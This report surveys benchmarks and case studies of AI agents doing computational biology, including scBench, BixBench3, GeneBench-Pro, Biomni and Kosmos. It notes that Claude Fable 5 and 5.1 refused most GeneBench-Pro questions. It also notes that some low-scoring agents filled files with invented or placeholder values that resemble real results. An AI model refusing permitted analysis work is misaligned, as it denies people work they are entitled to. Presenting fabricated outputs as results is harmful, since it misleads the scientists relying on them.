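The decoy tests produced two errors. In the gene cluster task, the agent selected every file with a certain ending and so included the genome of an unrelated bacterium. In the bacterial community task, it used a viral database that the team had planted, although the task required a bacterial one. A procedure that named the permitted inputs would have prevented both mistakes, if someone had listed the right files beforehand.

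The team padded the prompts with about 800 to 1,900 words of related but unnecessary background, and completion fell by an average of 28 percentage points. It fell by 100 points in three tasks, where the agent kept restating the assignment and then stopped without producing useful files. These failures are easy to notice, unlike the wrong answer about cystic fibrosis.

The average is uncertain because each task had only one padded run. On the *E. coli* task, completion rose by 75 points with padding, so the original run had completed at most a quarter of the steps. Irrelevant text is unlikely to have helped that much. More likely, completion varies between runs, in which case some of the large falls may also be partly due to chance.

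### Questions with one right answer

CompBioBench, from the biotechnology company Genentech, measures correctness more directly. Its data release of 6 April, *CompBioBench v1* (2026), contains 100 questions with their input files, on topics ranging from human genetics to single-cell analysis and machine learning.

To write questions that need several steps but have a single right answer, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*, created synthetic data, altered real data, or removed and scrambled the descriptions accompanying real datasets. For example, if a designer removes the label that says which tissue a sample came from, an agent can work out the tissue from gene activity, and the designer still knows the answer. The agents started with almost no software installed and had to find the tools and outside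 data they needed.

In the original results from April 2026, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 answered 83% of questions correctly, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro 82%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 81%. A later revision added Opus 4.7, which scored 78%. With 100 questions, sampling error alone is about 7 or 8 points in either direction, so these scores are too close to rank the four. The gaps were wider on the hardest questions, where Opus 4.6 scored 69%, GPT-5.4 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%.

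Nair and colleagues read the results favourably because general-purpose agents did the analyses from start to finish without a prepared environment or specialised biological software. Their result is stronger evidence for free agents than a completion rate, since an agent that finished with a wrong answer received no credit. As the paper's title states, the result holds for well-scoped and verifiable problems, and an analyst with a new disease dataset may have a problem that is neither.

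Newer models have also done well on similar questions. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* introduced a set of tasks based on data without its descriptions. On 5 November 2026, the best score on these tasks in a ranking by the evaluation company Vals AI was 81%. The tasks appear to be harder than those in CompBioBench, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60% on them and 82% on CompBioBench, so the 81% does not show that progress had stopped since the spring.

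Another favourable result comes from BixBench, a set of questions about computational biology data. Its creators reported that leading agents answered about 17% to 21% of open-answer questions correctly. Curators later removed or revised ambiguous questions and kept 50. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 88% and Opus 4.7 84% on these in 2026, both with written guides to scientific tasks but no web access. Better models account for some of the rise, but the ambiguous questions had also made agents look worse than they were.

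### One step at a time

*scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests individual decisions instead of whole pipelines. The benchmark, from the company LatchBio, has 394 problems in single-cell analysis, which measures molecules such as RNA in thousands of separate cells. Each problem gives the agent a snapshot of real data taken just before one step of an analysis. The agent carries out the step and returns a structured answer, which a deterministic program marks as pass or fail.

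One problem asks for the percentages of five types of blood cell, and each must be within 5 percentage points of the reference. The team obtained reference answers by rerunning published analyses. It then tried other valid methods and set the tolerances wide enough to accept their results. It also removed stored results from which an agent could have copied the answer.

On scBench, eight models attempted each problem three times in the same simple harness, with at most 100 actions and normally ten minutes. In February 2026, accuracy ranged from 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the models were also tested in BioAgent Bench. Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps there, using Codex CLI, but passed only 50% of attempts on scBench. The corresponding figures were 92.5% and 45% for GPT-5.2, 92.5% and 44% for Sonnet 4.5, and about 38% on both for GPT-5.1. The two benchmarks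 differ in tasks, harnesses and time limits, so the gaps do not directly measure how many completed steps were wrong. But the large gaps for the three stronger models fit Yang and colleagues' finding that agents often finish without the right result.

Accuracy depended strongly on the kind of step. The eight models averaged 70% on normalisation and 55% on quality control, but 38% on grouping cells, 35% on naming cell types and 27% on finding genes that differ between conditions. Normalisation often requires only the right standard function, whereas the other steps require an agent to choose cells, marker genes or statistical tests that suit the experiment.

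These scores are well below the 95% per step assumed in the earlier example. For Opus 4.6, the accuracies on quality control, normalisation, dimensionality reduction, grouping, cell naming and gene comparison multiply to about 3%. This does not predict the success rate of a whole analysis, because Workman and colleagues concentrated on the stages where datasets differ most, and an answer just outside the tolerance would not necessarily spoil later steps. But a pipeline with several such decisions is unlikely to be right throughout if nobody checks them.

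The measuring technology affected accuracy as much as the choice of model did. Average accuracy was 59% on data from CSGenetics and 26% on data from MissionBio, whose instrument measures selected DNA and proteins instead of RNA from all genes. Workman and colleagues suggest that models have been trained on fewer examples of MissionBio analyses. An agent may therefore do well on a common type of data and give little warning that its usual methods don't suit a rarer one.

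Later models improved unevenly. LatchBio's *scBench Updates*, online by 12 May 2026, reports results on a version of the benchmark revised after further review by scientists. Accuracy doubled with Gemini 3.1, rose modestly with Opus 4.7 and did not improve significantly with GPT-5.5. The reviewers saw agents examine the data more thoroughly before choosing a method and check their own work more often. This supports the view that better models will supply some of the procedural control themselves.

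The remaining mistakes included treating cells as independent samples. A study with 5,000 cells from each of six patients has 30,000 cells but only six independent samples. A test that treats each cell as a sample can make ordinary differences between people look like strong effects of a disease. An expert could write a rule requiring the agent to combine each patient's cells before testing, and a harness could enforce it. It is much harder to write a rule for correctly naming an unfamiliar group of cells.

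Tests in neighbouring fields gave similar scores through 2026. LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology*, online by 20 May, reports scores of 57.6% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for Opus 4.7 on data that record where in a tissue each measurement came from. Both models scored nearly the same as their predecessors. On 25 November, LatchBio reported that the best of 38 agent configurations passed 49.7% of its runs on 49 proteomics problems. In *BIABench* (2026), a September test with 16 image-analysis tasks, Claude Code had a mean outcome score of 0.65 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.63 with Opus 5. On these tasks, agents designed for biology did no better overall than general coding agents.

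Opus 4.6 scored 81% on CompBioBench and 53% on scBench, so it is hard to give a single accuracy for routine biological work. CompBioBench uses questions built around a known answer and allows each agent to run in its developer's harness. scBench draws its questions from decisions in real analyses, where valid methods can differ, and uses a minimal harness with a short time limit. Opus 4.6 took an average of five minutes per problem, so the limit may have cut off some of its longer attempts.

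### Short tasks, known answers and few repeats

All three benchmarks are too short to show how errors build up over a large study. Each scBench problem covers one step, and Workman and colleagues say the problems do not capture compounding errors. BioAgent Bench tasks use about six tools on average. Yang and colleagues also built a set of workflows that average 13 tools, with completion counting for 60% of the score and biological correctness for 40%. Their trained agent scored 0.78 on the five smallest test workflows and 0.39 on the ten largest. *BixBench3* (2026) extends testing to entire published studies.

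Benchmark designers also need answers they can defend, so they tend to exclude the most disputed decisions. For example, whether a patient with cirrhosis counts as a case or a control depends on the research question, so a designer who wants one indisputable answer would have to specify the classification in the prompt. The agent then faces an easier problem than an analyst who has to define the disease. Answers can also leak. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* warns that solutions posted online may interfere with runs, since agents with web access could find them.

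Repeatability is the least measured of the three meanings of "reliable". An average accuracy of 50% could come from an agent that always solves the same half of the problems, or from one that solves each problem half the time. Rerunning an analysis would often expose the second agent's errors but not the first's, because the first would give the same wrong answer each time. The scBench paper averages its three attempts per problem, so readers can't tell from its published accuracies which kind of agent it tested.

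*scBench-Long* (June 2026) tests agents on longer single-cell analyses and reports whether repeated runs agree on success. Its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, attempted each of 21 problems three times and passed 25% of the 63 runs. It solved eight problems at least once, but only two every time. For the other six, a scientist who ran the agent once could have received either a right or a wrong conclusion.

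## Tests on whole published studies

A published study usually contains several connected analyses, some of which take many hours to run. In August 2026, the company Edison Scientific released *BixBench3*, a benchmark in which agents receive the raw data from 20 published studies and try to reproduce the tables behind the findings. The tasks are much larger than those in BioAgent Bench, which excluded analyses that take more than four hours. The best model reproduced 48% of the tables closely enough to pass.

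### From a study to a dependency graph

For each study, the Edison team listed the artifacts that support its findings and worked out which depend on which. This gives a dependency graph with the raw data at its root.

One of the studies concerns *tcer-1*, a gene in the worm *C. elegans*. The scientists compared normal worms with two mutant strains, taking three samples of each. They sequenced messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, and small RNAs, which help regulate genes.

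The agent first turns the messenger RNA data into a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. This table is one step from the raw data, so its depth is 1. It then compares each mutant strain with the normal worms (depth 2) and lists the genes whose activity changed at least twofold in both strains (depth 3). The agent does the same for the small RNAs, then combines the two branches to find genes whose small RNAs fell while their messenger RNA rose, or the reverse.

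The worm study has 14 artifacts, the most of any task, and the median task has five. Of the 138 artifacts in the benchmark, 56 are at depth 1, 44 at depth 2 and 38 at depth 3 or more.

Every prompt contains detailed method guidance. For the worm study, the prompt names the program for each stage, usually with the exact version, and gives the settings for trimming the data and the thresholds for counting a gene as changed. It also lists the columns each artifact must have. The agent must report any departure from this guidance, but nothing in the harness prevents one. The agents are therefore unconstrained but have a written procedure, like the general agents given the full GenoMAS guidelines.

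The agents worked in a simple loop of model responses and tool calls, with up to 24 hours, 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They could install software and download reference genomes. A language model screened their other requests for web access and blocked any that might reveal the published results.

### Scoring an artifact

A deterministic program compares each artifact with the published version. For a table of gene expression values, it multiplies three numbers:

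artifact score = row F1 × column F1 × concordance

Row F1 measures how well the agent's genes match the published ones, and column F1 does the same for the samples. Concordance measures how well the values agree:

concordance = 2sₓᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means of the published values and the agent's values, sₓ² and sᵧ² are their variances, and sₓᵧ is their covariance. Unlike an ordinary correlation, concordance falls if the agent's values are on the wrong scale. If the published values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the agent returns double each value, the correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.44. For some tables the program takes logarithms first, which reduces this penalty. Other kinds of artifact need other measures, such as agreement between cell-type labels.

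Suppose the published worm table has 20,000 genes and nine samples. The agent's table also has 20,000 genes, of which 19,000 match, so row F1 is 0.95. All nine sample names match, so column F1 is 1. If the concordance is 0.90, the score is 0.95 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the artifact passes the 0.80 threshold. If the agent had misnamed one sample, column F1 would be 0.89 and the artifact would fail with a score of 0.76.

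The threshold is based on expert ratings, from 1 to 5, of 25 artifacts made by one model, GLM 5.2. A rating of 4 meant that the differences from the published artifact did not change its main interpretation. Artifacts rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, and the team made this the threshold. Because 0.80 is an average, some artifacts that the experts accepted presumably scored lower, so an artifact that fails may still be useful to a biologist.

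Each artifact has only one reference answer, so the prompts prescribe methods. Otherwise, an agent that chose a different but valid method could get different values and fail. The reference answers also contain any errors in the original papers. If the scientists mislabelled a sample, an agent that labelled it correctly would lose marks.

### Scores and costs

A model's score is the share of artifacts that pass in each study, averaged over the 20 studies. In the August results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.48, Kimi K3 scored 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46. The weakest of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 0.00.

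Each model attempted each study only once, so the results can't show whether a second run would agree with the first or reliably rank the leading models. In a study with five artifacts, passing one more artifact would raise a model's overall score by 0.01.

An average attempt took 6.8 hours, cost $43 and used 102 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The longest attempts used the full 24 hours, and costs reached $525. Higher spending did not reliably improve results. The most expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost an average of $129 per study and scored 0.25.

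Edison has since added seven newer models to the *BixBench3* leaderboard. The table shows a selection of its entries as of 30 November 2026.

| Model | Added in 2026 | Score | Average cost per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 October | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with fallback) | 21 September | 0.515 | $65.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 September | 0.502 | $42.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 September | 0.492 | $44.23 |
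| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 August | 0.480 | $33.88 |
| Kimi K3 | 26 August | 0.470 | $15.34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 30 September | 0.470 | $13.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30 September | 0.369 | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26 August | 0.364 | $8.47 |

The best score rose by only 0.04 between August and October, but similar scores became much cheaper to achieve. GPT-6 Sol scored within 0.01 of GPT-5.6 Sol at 40% of the price, and GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.4 Mini at about a seventh of the price. At these prices, a laboratory could more easily afford to run an analysis several times and compare the results.

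A perfect score may be impossible for any agent, because some published artifacts may contain errors and some prompts may leave out a detail of the original method. It is unknown how much these problems lower the highest achievable score.

### Longer chains and larger datasets

Average pass rates across the 13 models were 0.30 at depth 1, 0.44 at depth 2 and 0.24 at depth 3 or more. If errors simply compounded, with the same 0.30 chance of success at each step, the formula pⁿ would give pass rates of 0.09 at depth 2 and 0.03 at depth 3.

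One possible reason for the rise at depth 2 is that an artifact can fail and still be good enough for the next step. For example, if an agent's expression values are all double the published ones, the table may fail on concordance. But the ratio between mutant and normal worms stays the same, so the comparison between them can still pass.

Some later artifacts may also be easier to match, since a gene list needs only the right names, whereas an expression table needs the right genes, samples and values. Studies also contribute different numbers of artifacts at each depth, so differences between the averages partly reflect differences between studies.

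The drop from 0.44 to 0.24 looks more like compounding, and six of the 13 models did significantly worse at depth 3 or more. The *BixBench3* paper suggests that early errors build up over long chains and that models have trouble staying coherent over long contexts. Or the later analyses may just be harder. Comparing later artifacts whose inputs passed with those whose inputs failed could separate these explanations.

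The size of the data made a larger difference. Models averaged 0.37 on studies with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Judging from the published averages, only about three of the 20 studies were in the largest group, and these may have been difficult for other reasons.

Size itself may still matter. Large files take longer to process, so an agent that discovers a mistake late may not have time to start again within 24 hours. An early check, for instance on the first sample, could be especially valuable because one bad setting can waste hours of computing.

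### How the runs failed

GPT-5.5 read a condensed log of each run and gave the run up to ten labels for what had gone wrong. Two labels were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring runs as in all runs: stopping before all the required files existed, and retrying nearly the same failed command without finding out why it had failed. Of the 65 highest-scoring runs, only one stopped early and none got stuck in retries.

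In low-scoring runs, agents were also more likely to fail to set up the necessary software, leave out some of the data, or fill files with invented or placeholder values. Such files can look like real results, and BioAgent Bench could have counted them as finished steps in its completion rate.

GPT-5.5 could see each run's scores when it chose the labels, which may have led it to look harder for faults in low-scoring runs. This weakens the evidence from the close relationship between labels and scores. One label, for using the right method with the wrong settings, was less common in low-scoring runs, probably because many of them failed before the settings mattered.

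A harness could prevent several of these failures without biological judgement. Agents in BixBench3 ended a run by calling a "submit" tool. The harness could reject that call until every required file exists, has the right columns and covers every sample. It could also block an agent from repeating a failed command unchanged, and start with the necessary programs installed. Realistic invented values would be harder to catch.

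Claude Opus 5 lost many marks because it wrote some tables in the wrong format in three studies, which a simple format check could have caught. In one study, it replaced required column names such as "col0_gene_id" with plant strain names such as "Col-0", so the grading program treated those columns as missing.

Opus 5 scored 0.41 overall and came seventh. Without the three studies, it would have scored 0.455, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.458. These figures imply that Opus 5 averaged about 0.13 on the three studies and GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.60. The prompt gave the required column names, so a deterministic check could have listed the missing ones for the agent before it submitted its work.

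These failures make a good case for enforced checks, but they don't show how much the checks would improve the results. Edison did not test a guided system, one whose harness enforces the method guidance. Such a system might stop an agent from finishing early, but the artifact could still fail for another reason. The scores do show that even the best agents fell short of the pass mark on about half of the artifacts when given a detailed written procedure.

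### Problems without a written method

Sometimes nobody can write the full procedure in advance because the right method depends on what the data contain. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests agents on 129 such problems in genetics and related fields. The prompt defines the quantity to estimate, and the agent chooses the method. Each problem contains 3 to 13 dependent decisions, with a median of six. Li and Ho, who work at OpenAI, estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours to solve a typical problem without help.

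One problem concerns DRX1, an invented gene for a disease that a child can develop only if both parents carry a faulty copy. A person of African ancestry has tested negative, and the agent has to estimate the chance that this person and a partner will conceive an affected child:

chance of being a carrier despite the test × share of partners who are carriers × ¼

The right answer is about 0.0396 × 0.28 × 0.25, or 0.28%. To get 0.0396, the agent has to notice that the test misses one type of mutation more often in people of African ancestry. To get 0.28, it has to estimate the share of carriers among all potential partners, including those who have not taken the test. An agent that skips either adjustment gets a wrong percentage that still looks plausible.

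Li and Ho simulated all the data, so they could make sure that each problem had one right answer and that plausible mistakes gave clearly different numbers. They argue that real data can make long problems look harder than they are, because every decision is another chance for an agent to make a defensible choice that the benchmark's designers did not consider. If sound analysts had a 10% chance of doing this at each of six decisions, the grader would fail 47% of them. Falling scores on longer analyses of real data therefore don't prove that agents' errors are compounding.

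In the June 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass rate of 28.7%, and a more expensive Pro version reached 31.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 4.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each problem about ten times and failed every time on 46% of them. If its attempts had been independent, that figure would have been about 3%. Retries would therefore rarely have helped with the problems it got wrong.

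Agents often noticed a fault in the data but did not change their analysis enough to deal with it. In one problem, the agent had to estimate how a gene variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six of the protein's fragments. GPT-5.5 removed four contaminated calibration runs but averaged all six fragments, although two responded to the variant differently from the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether the fragments agreed and left those two out.

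A harness might narrow this gap by requiring the agent to state how each fault it finds will affect the later steps. But the harness could specify which change to make only if an expert had foreseen the fault.

Newer models do better on these problems. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 37.1% for that model, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 28.7% in June, so the test or its settings may have changed, and it is safer to compare only the two September scores. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions, so a capable model can also be unreliable because it declines to do the work.

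### Biological conclusions from real data

LatchBio's two longer benchmarks use real data and also leave the method to the agent. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialBench-Long, which has 24 problems from four studies that map cells and gene activity within tissue. *scBench-Long* has 21 problems from five single-cell studies. In both, the agent gives its conclusion in a fixed vocabulary so that a program can grade it.

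One SpatialBench-Long problem concerns lung tumours in mice. The original scientists engineered the tumour cells to accumulate heritable DNA edits, so cells with similar edits are closely related. The agent has to find the parts of a tumour most closely related to distant metastases, then decide which patterns of gene activity are stronger or weaker there than in the rest of the tumour.

The grader accepts fibrosis as one of the stronger patterns but does not accept collagen deposition. A biologist might object, because fibrosis involves collagen deposition. Diks and colleagues tried several ways of analysing the data before ruling out such alternatives, but they acknowledge that a fixed answer can penalise valid conclusions. They also dropped many published claims that they could not reproduce robustly from the data, which suggests that errors in source papers are a concern for BixBench3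 too.

Three combinations of model and harness tied for the best score on SpatialBench-Long, each passing 8 of 72 runs (11%): GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.5 in the Pi harness, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Pi. Each solved four or five problems at least once, but succeeded in most of its attempts on only two.

The harness made some difference on scBench-Long, where the best agent passed 25% of its runs. GPT-5.4 passed six of 63 runs in Pi and two in Codex. GPT-5.5 passed ten in each, but not on the same set of problems. These were general harnesses, so the differences do not measure the effect of procedural control. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* also reports that open-source harnesses with fewer tools led to faster and cheaper runs.

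To see where agents went wrong, Diks and colleagues read 75 SpatialBench-Long runs and sorted them by the main problem:

| Main problem | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete final answer after most of the work | 38 |
| Missed important information about the samples | 12 |
| Compared the wrong groups | 10 |
| Used an unsuitable method for spatial data | 6 |
| Relied on general biological knowledge instead of the data | 6 |
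| Failed in computing or data handling | 3 |

The team chose these runs to cover a range of cases, so the figures are not failure rates. They do suggest a different pattern from the weakest BixBench3 runs, where agents often failed to get the software working or stopped early. One likely reason is that SpatialBench-Long tasks take minutes rather than hours, so less computing can go wrong.

Diks and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to local errors that compound. This may explain many of the failures, but the largest group suggests that an agent can do most of the analysis well and still choose the wrong conclusion.

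Model judges also scored each run on the key decisions that the designers expected from any sound analysis. Runs with the right final answer earned only 72% of these points on average, and failed runs earned 46%. The judges may have overlooked something, or some successful agents may have taken a different valid route. If some agents did, a harness that required every expected decision would have rejected some correct analyses.

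Agents on *scBench-Long* often trusted familiar biology over the data. In one problem, the designers swapped the labels for single cells and clusters of attached cells but left the gene activity unchanged. Agents could have found the swap by checking the labels against the gene activity, but many adjusted their results to fit the expected biology. The BioAgent Bench agent that accepted scrambled family information made a similar mistake.

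In another problem, certain gene activity was more common in tumour cells attached to immune cells, but the data could not show whether it came before the contact or resulted from it. No agent passed, and many claimed a cause anyway.

### Following a method and choosing one

All four benchmarks tested GPT-5.5. It scored much higher on BixBench3, where the prompts gave the method:

| Benchmark | Data | Method in prompt | What earns credit | Best original score | GPT-5.5 |
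|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench3 | 20 published studies | Yes | Each artifact that passes | 48% | 43% |
| GeneBench-Pro | 129 simulated problems | No | A fully correct answer | 31.5% | 12.0% |
| SpatialBench-Long | 24 problems from 4 studies | No | A fully correct answer | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| scBench-Long | 21 problems from 5 studies | No | A fully correct answer | 25.4% | 15.9% |

The gap probably exaggerates the value of a written method, because the benchmarks are scored differently. An agent gets credit on BixBench3 for each correct artifact, even if the rest of the study is wrong, while the other benchmarks require a fully correct answer.

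Differences between models are more informative. GLM 5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on BixBench3 (0.46 against 0.48) but scored far lower on GeneBench-Pro (4.6% against 28.7%). Requiring a fully correct answer magnifies small differences in skill, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If every problem involved six independent and equally difficult decisions, GLM 5.2 would have to get about 60% of the decisions right to earn its score, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 81%.

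A written method, even one that no software enforces, may therefore help a weaker model keep up with a stronger one. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks also differ in topic, data size and internet access. A direct test would give the same models the same studies with and without the method guidance.

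## Research results and expert comparisons from agents that plan their own steps

Benchmarks use questions that someone has already answered, so they can't show whether an agent can find something new. Supporters of general autonomy also point to research that agents have done. Most of the biological evidence discussed here comes from three systems. Biomni appeared in *Science* in July 2026, and Robin in *Nature* the same year. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific presented in November 2025, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours.

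### How Biomni plans an analysis

Huang and colleagues first worked out which tools a general biologist would need. They had a language model list the tasks, software and databases in the 100 most recent papers from each of 25 subject categories on bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints. They kept about 1,900 tasks that recur often, then dropped duplicates and anything a model could do with a few lines of code. The resulting environment has 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

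For each user request, a separate language model picks the resources that seem relevant, so the main model doesn't have to read about all of them. The main model then writes its plan as a numbered list and its code in Python, R or Bash, and revises both until it reaches an answer.

In one example from the paper, the task is to find out whether cancer-related genes are unusually common among the genes that differ between groups of cells. Without a sequence written in advance, Biomni plans to group the cells and find the differing genes, load lists of cancer-related genes, test for overlap, and compare the result with published work. Because each step is code, the agent can also add a loop or combine a specialised tool with ordinary data handling.

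This flexibility extends to database queries. The agent writes its request in plain language and a model translates it into a query, so two runs that follow the same plan could still retrieve different records.

### Comparisons with human experts

In their 2025 preprint, Huang and colleagues tested Biomni on 315 multiple-choice questions and averaged three runs. Biomni answered 74.4% of the database questions correctly, compared with 74.7% for human experts. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored 81.9% and the experts scored 78.8%. A simpler coding agent scored 40.8% on the database questions.

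The *Science* paper covers more than 400 tasks. According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), Biomni matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying disease-causing genes and finding new uses for existing drugs. It completed the analyses in minutes rather than the usual hours.

In the preprint's versions of the gene and drug tasks, the prompt included a list of candidates, which makes the problem easier than searching all 18,500 genes in an expression dataset. The team scored the drug choices by how well they agreed with doctors' off-label prescriptions, which are for uses that regulators have not approved. An agent could score well by recommending a commonly prescribed drug that doesn't work.

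The preprint describes in more detail a comparison on cloning, which means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier molecule so that cells can copy it. Biomni, a trainee with a master's degree and a postdoctoral scientist with at least five years' experience each wrote protocols for ten cloning tasks. Expert reviewers scored the protocols without knowing who had written them. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that Biomni averaged about 4.5 out of 5, level with the postdoctoral scientist and above the trainee.

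Blind review makes this a fairer comparison than most. But it included only one expert and one trainee, so it can't show how much experts differ, and "expert level" means the level of that one expert. The reported time savings also exclude the time spent checking the agent's work. Biomni's developers say that a scientist has to verify its work, and verifying an unfamiliar analysis can take longer than running it.

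### Biomni's case studies

In one case study, a researcher gave Biomni 458 spreadsheets of readings from sensors worn by 30 people and asked about patterns in body temperature. The files had different formats and inconsistent labels. Biomni wrote and ran a ten-step analysis that inferred meals from rises in glucose, then compared temperatures before and after each meal. Stanford University reports that this took 40 minutes. Jure Leskovec, the paper's senior author, estimates that a person would have needed 60 hours or more.

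The preprint reports an average temperature rise of 2.19°C after meals, with individual values from −0.11°C to 15.56°C. Its summary of Biomni's findings calls this a rise in core body temperature, but the sensors measured skin temperature. A 15.56°C rise from a normal core temperature of 37°C would bring it to almost 53°C, which nobody could survive. Skin readings can change that much for reasons unrelated to food, such as someone taking the sensor off. A simple range check would have caught this silent error.

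Biomni also reported that ten people slept most efficiently on Wednesdays. The data covered 227 nights, or about 32 for each day of the week. One day would rank highest even if the day of the week had no effect on sleep, so the pattern needs a statistical test or new data before anyone relies on it.

Another scientist used Biomni to study gene regulation in the developing human skeleton, with data from 336,162 cell nuclei. The run took just over five hours, during which the agent fixed coding problems such as mismatched variable names. It recovered known relationships among genes that control bone formation, which is a partial check on the analysis. It also identified three regulators with unexpectedly high activity, but these findings are still hypotheses. The scientist had supplied detailed instructions, and several of the ten steps follow the usual order of an existing program, pySCENIC,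 so the case is better evidence that Biomni can carry out a complex known method than that it can devise a new one.

In one case study, a scientist asked Biomni to plan how to insert a guide RNA, which directs the gene-editing system CRISPR to a chosen gene, into a standard carrier. The scientist followed the protocol exactly in the lab and sequenced DNA from two of the resulting bacterial colonies, both of which had the intended insertion. The sequencing did not test whether the guide disables its target gene. The team describes the experiment as a single demonstration, according to epocrates.

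### Kosmos

A scientist gives Kosmos an objective and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some analysing data and others searching the literature. It summarises the results in a shared record, called the world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. When it judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports. In an average run, it performs 166 data analyses and reads about 1,500 papers.

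In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to find their own evidence. They supported 79.4% of the statements overall, but the share varied by type of statement. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
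|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining sources | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Interpretations were the least accurate statements, and they are usually what a reader wants from a research report. Only 19 were checked, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. A conclusion can also depend on several statements. If it depended on four data analyses and one interpretation, and errors were independent, all five would be correct about 31% of the time.

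Kosmos has to cite code or a paper for every statement, so a reader can trace each claim. But this requirement only ensures that a citation is present, and 21 of the 102 statements still failed evaluation.

Mitchener and colleagues also highlight seven discoveries. Three reproduce scientists' earlier findings, and four add something new, including a proposed mechanism of ageing in neurons. In one of the reproductions, Kosmos received unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice. Like the original scientists, it concluded that cooling mainly affects how cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 molecules were also on the scientists' list. Kosmos also ruled out that the cells were making these building blocks from scratch. The data could not establish this, because they recorded amounts at one moment rather than rates of production.

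A study of scarring in the heart shows how the freedom to choose its own steps can help an agent recover from a failure. The scientists named the statistical software to use, but one of the specified steps failed, partly because the data stored very small p-values as zero. The agent, Kosmos, switched to another of the named methods. It reached the same leading protein as the human analysts, SOD2, and the two analyses shared 31 of 32 significant proteins. A fixed script would have stopped at the failed step or passed its output on. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant disrupts a particular binding site near the end of the SOD2 gene, although current databases list no such predicted site there.

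This kind of agreement confirms the calculation more than the biological conclusion, because Kosmos and the scientists analysed the same data. Laboratory tests of the SOD2 hypothesis were still under way when the paper appeared.

The team's collaborators estimated that the work done in an average 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.1 months. A separate calculation, which assumed 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, gave 4.1 months. Reading accounts for more than half of the 4.1 months, and a specialist might not need to read 1,500 papers to reach the same result.

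### An outside audit of three hypotheses

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos produced about radiation and cancer. They compared each with results from randomly chosen genes to see whether Kosmos's genes did better than chance. They classed one hypothesis as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false.

The hypothesis they called false held that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer. The data covered only four cell lines, and 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong as the DNA-repair genes did. Four lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance 8% of the time, and no result from this rank test could have reached the usual 5% threshold. The data were also too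 few to disprove the hypothesis. A minimum sample size in the harness could have stopped Kosmos from presenting it as a discovery.

The uncertain hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return. The set ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random gene sets did, but many random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients by just as much.

In the supported case, the activity of the gene CDO1 predicted how strongly 16 breast cancer cell lines responded to radiation. Only 0.39% of random genes predicted this as well. That is convincing if Kosmos chose CDO1 before looking at the data, but less so if it searched all the genes for a good predictor, because about 78 genes in a dataset of 20,000 would do at least as well. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the datasets Kosmos had analysed, so CDO1 still needs to be tested on new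 cells.

### Robin

Mitchener and colleagues describe Robin, an earlier system, as running automated cycles of literature search and data analysis, mainly to develop treatments. Robin proposed drugs for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape* lists these candidates among AI results validated in the laboratory or clinic, which it treats as the strongest evidence in the field.

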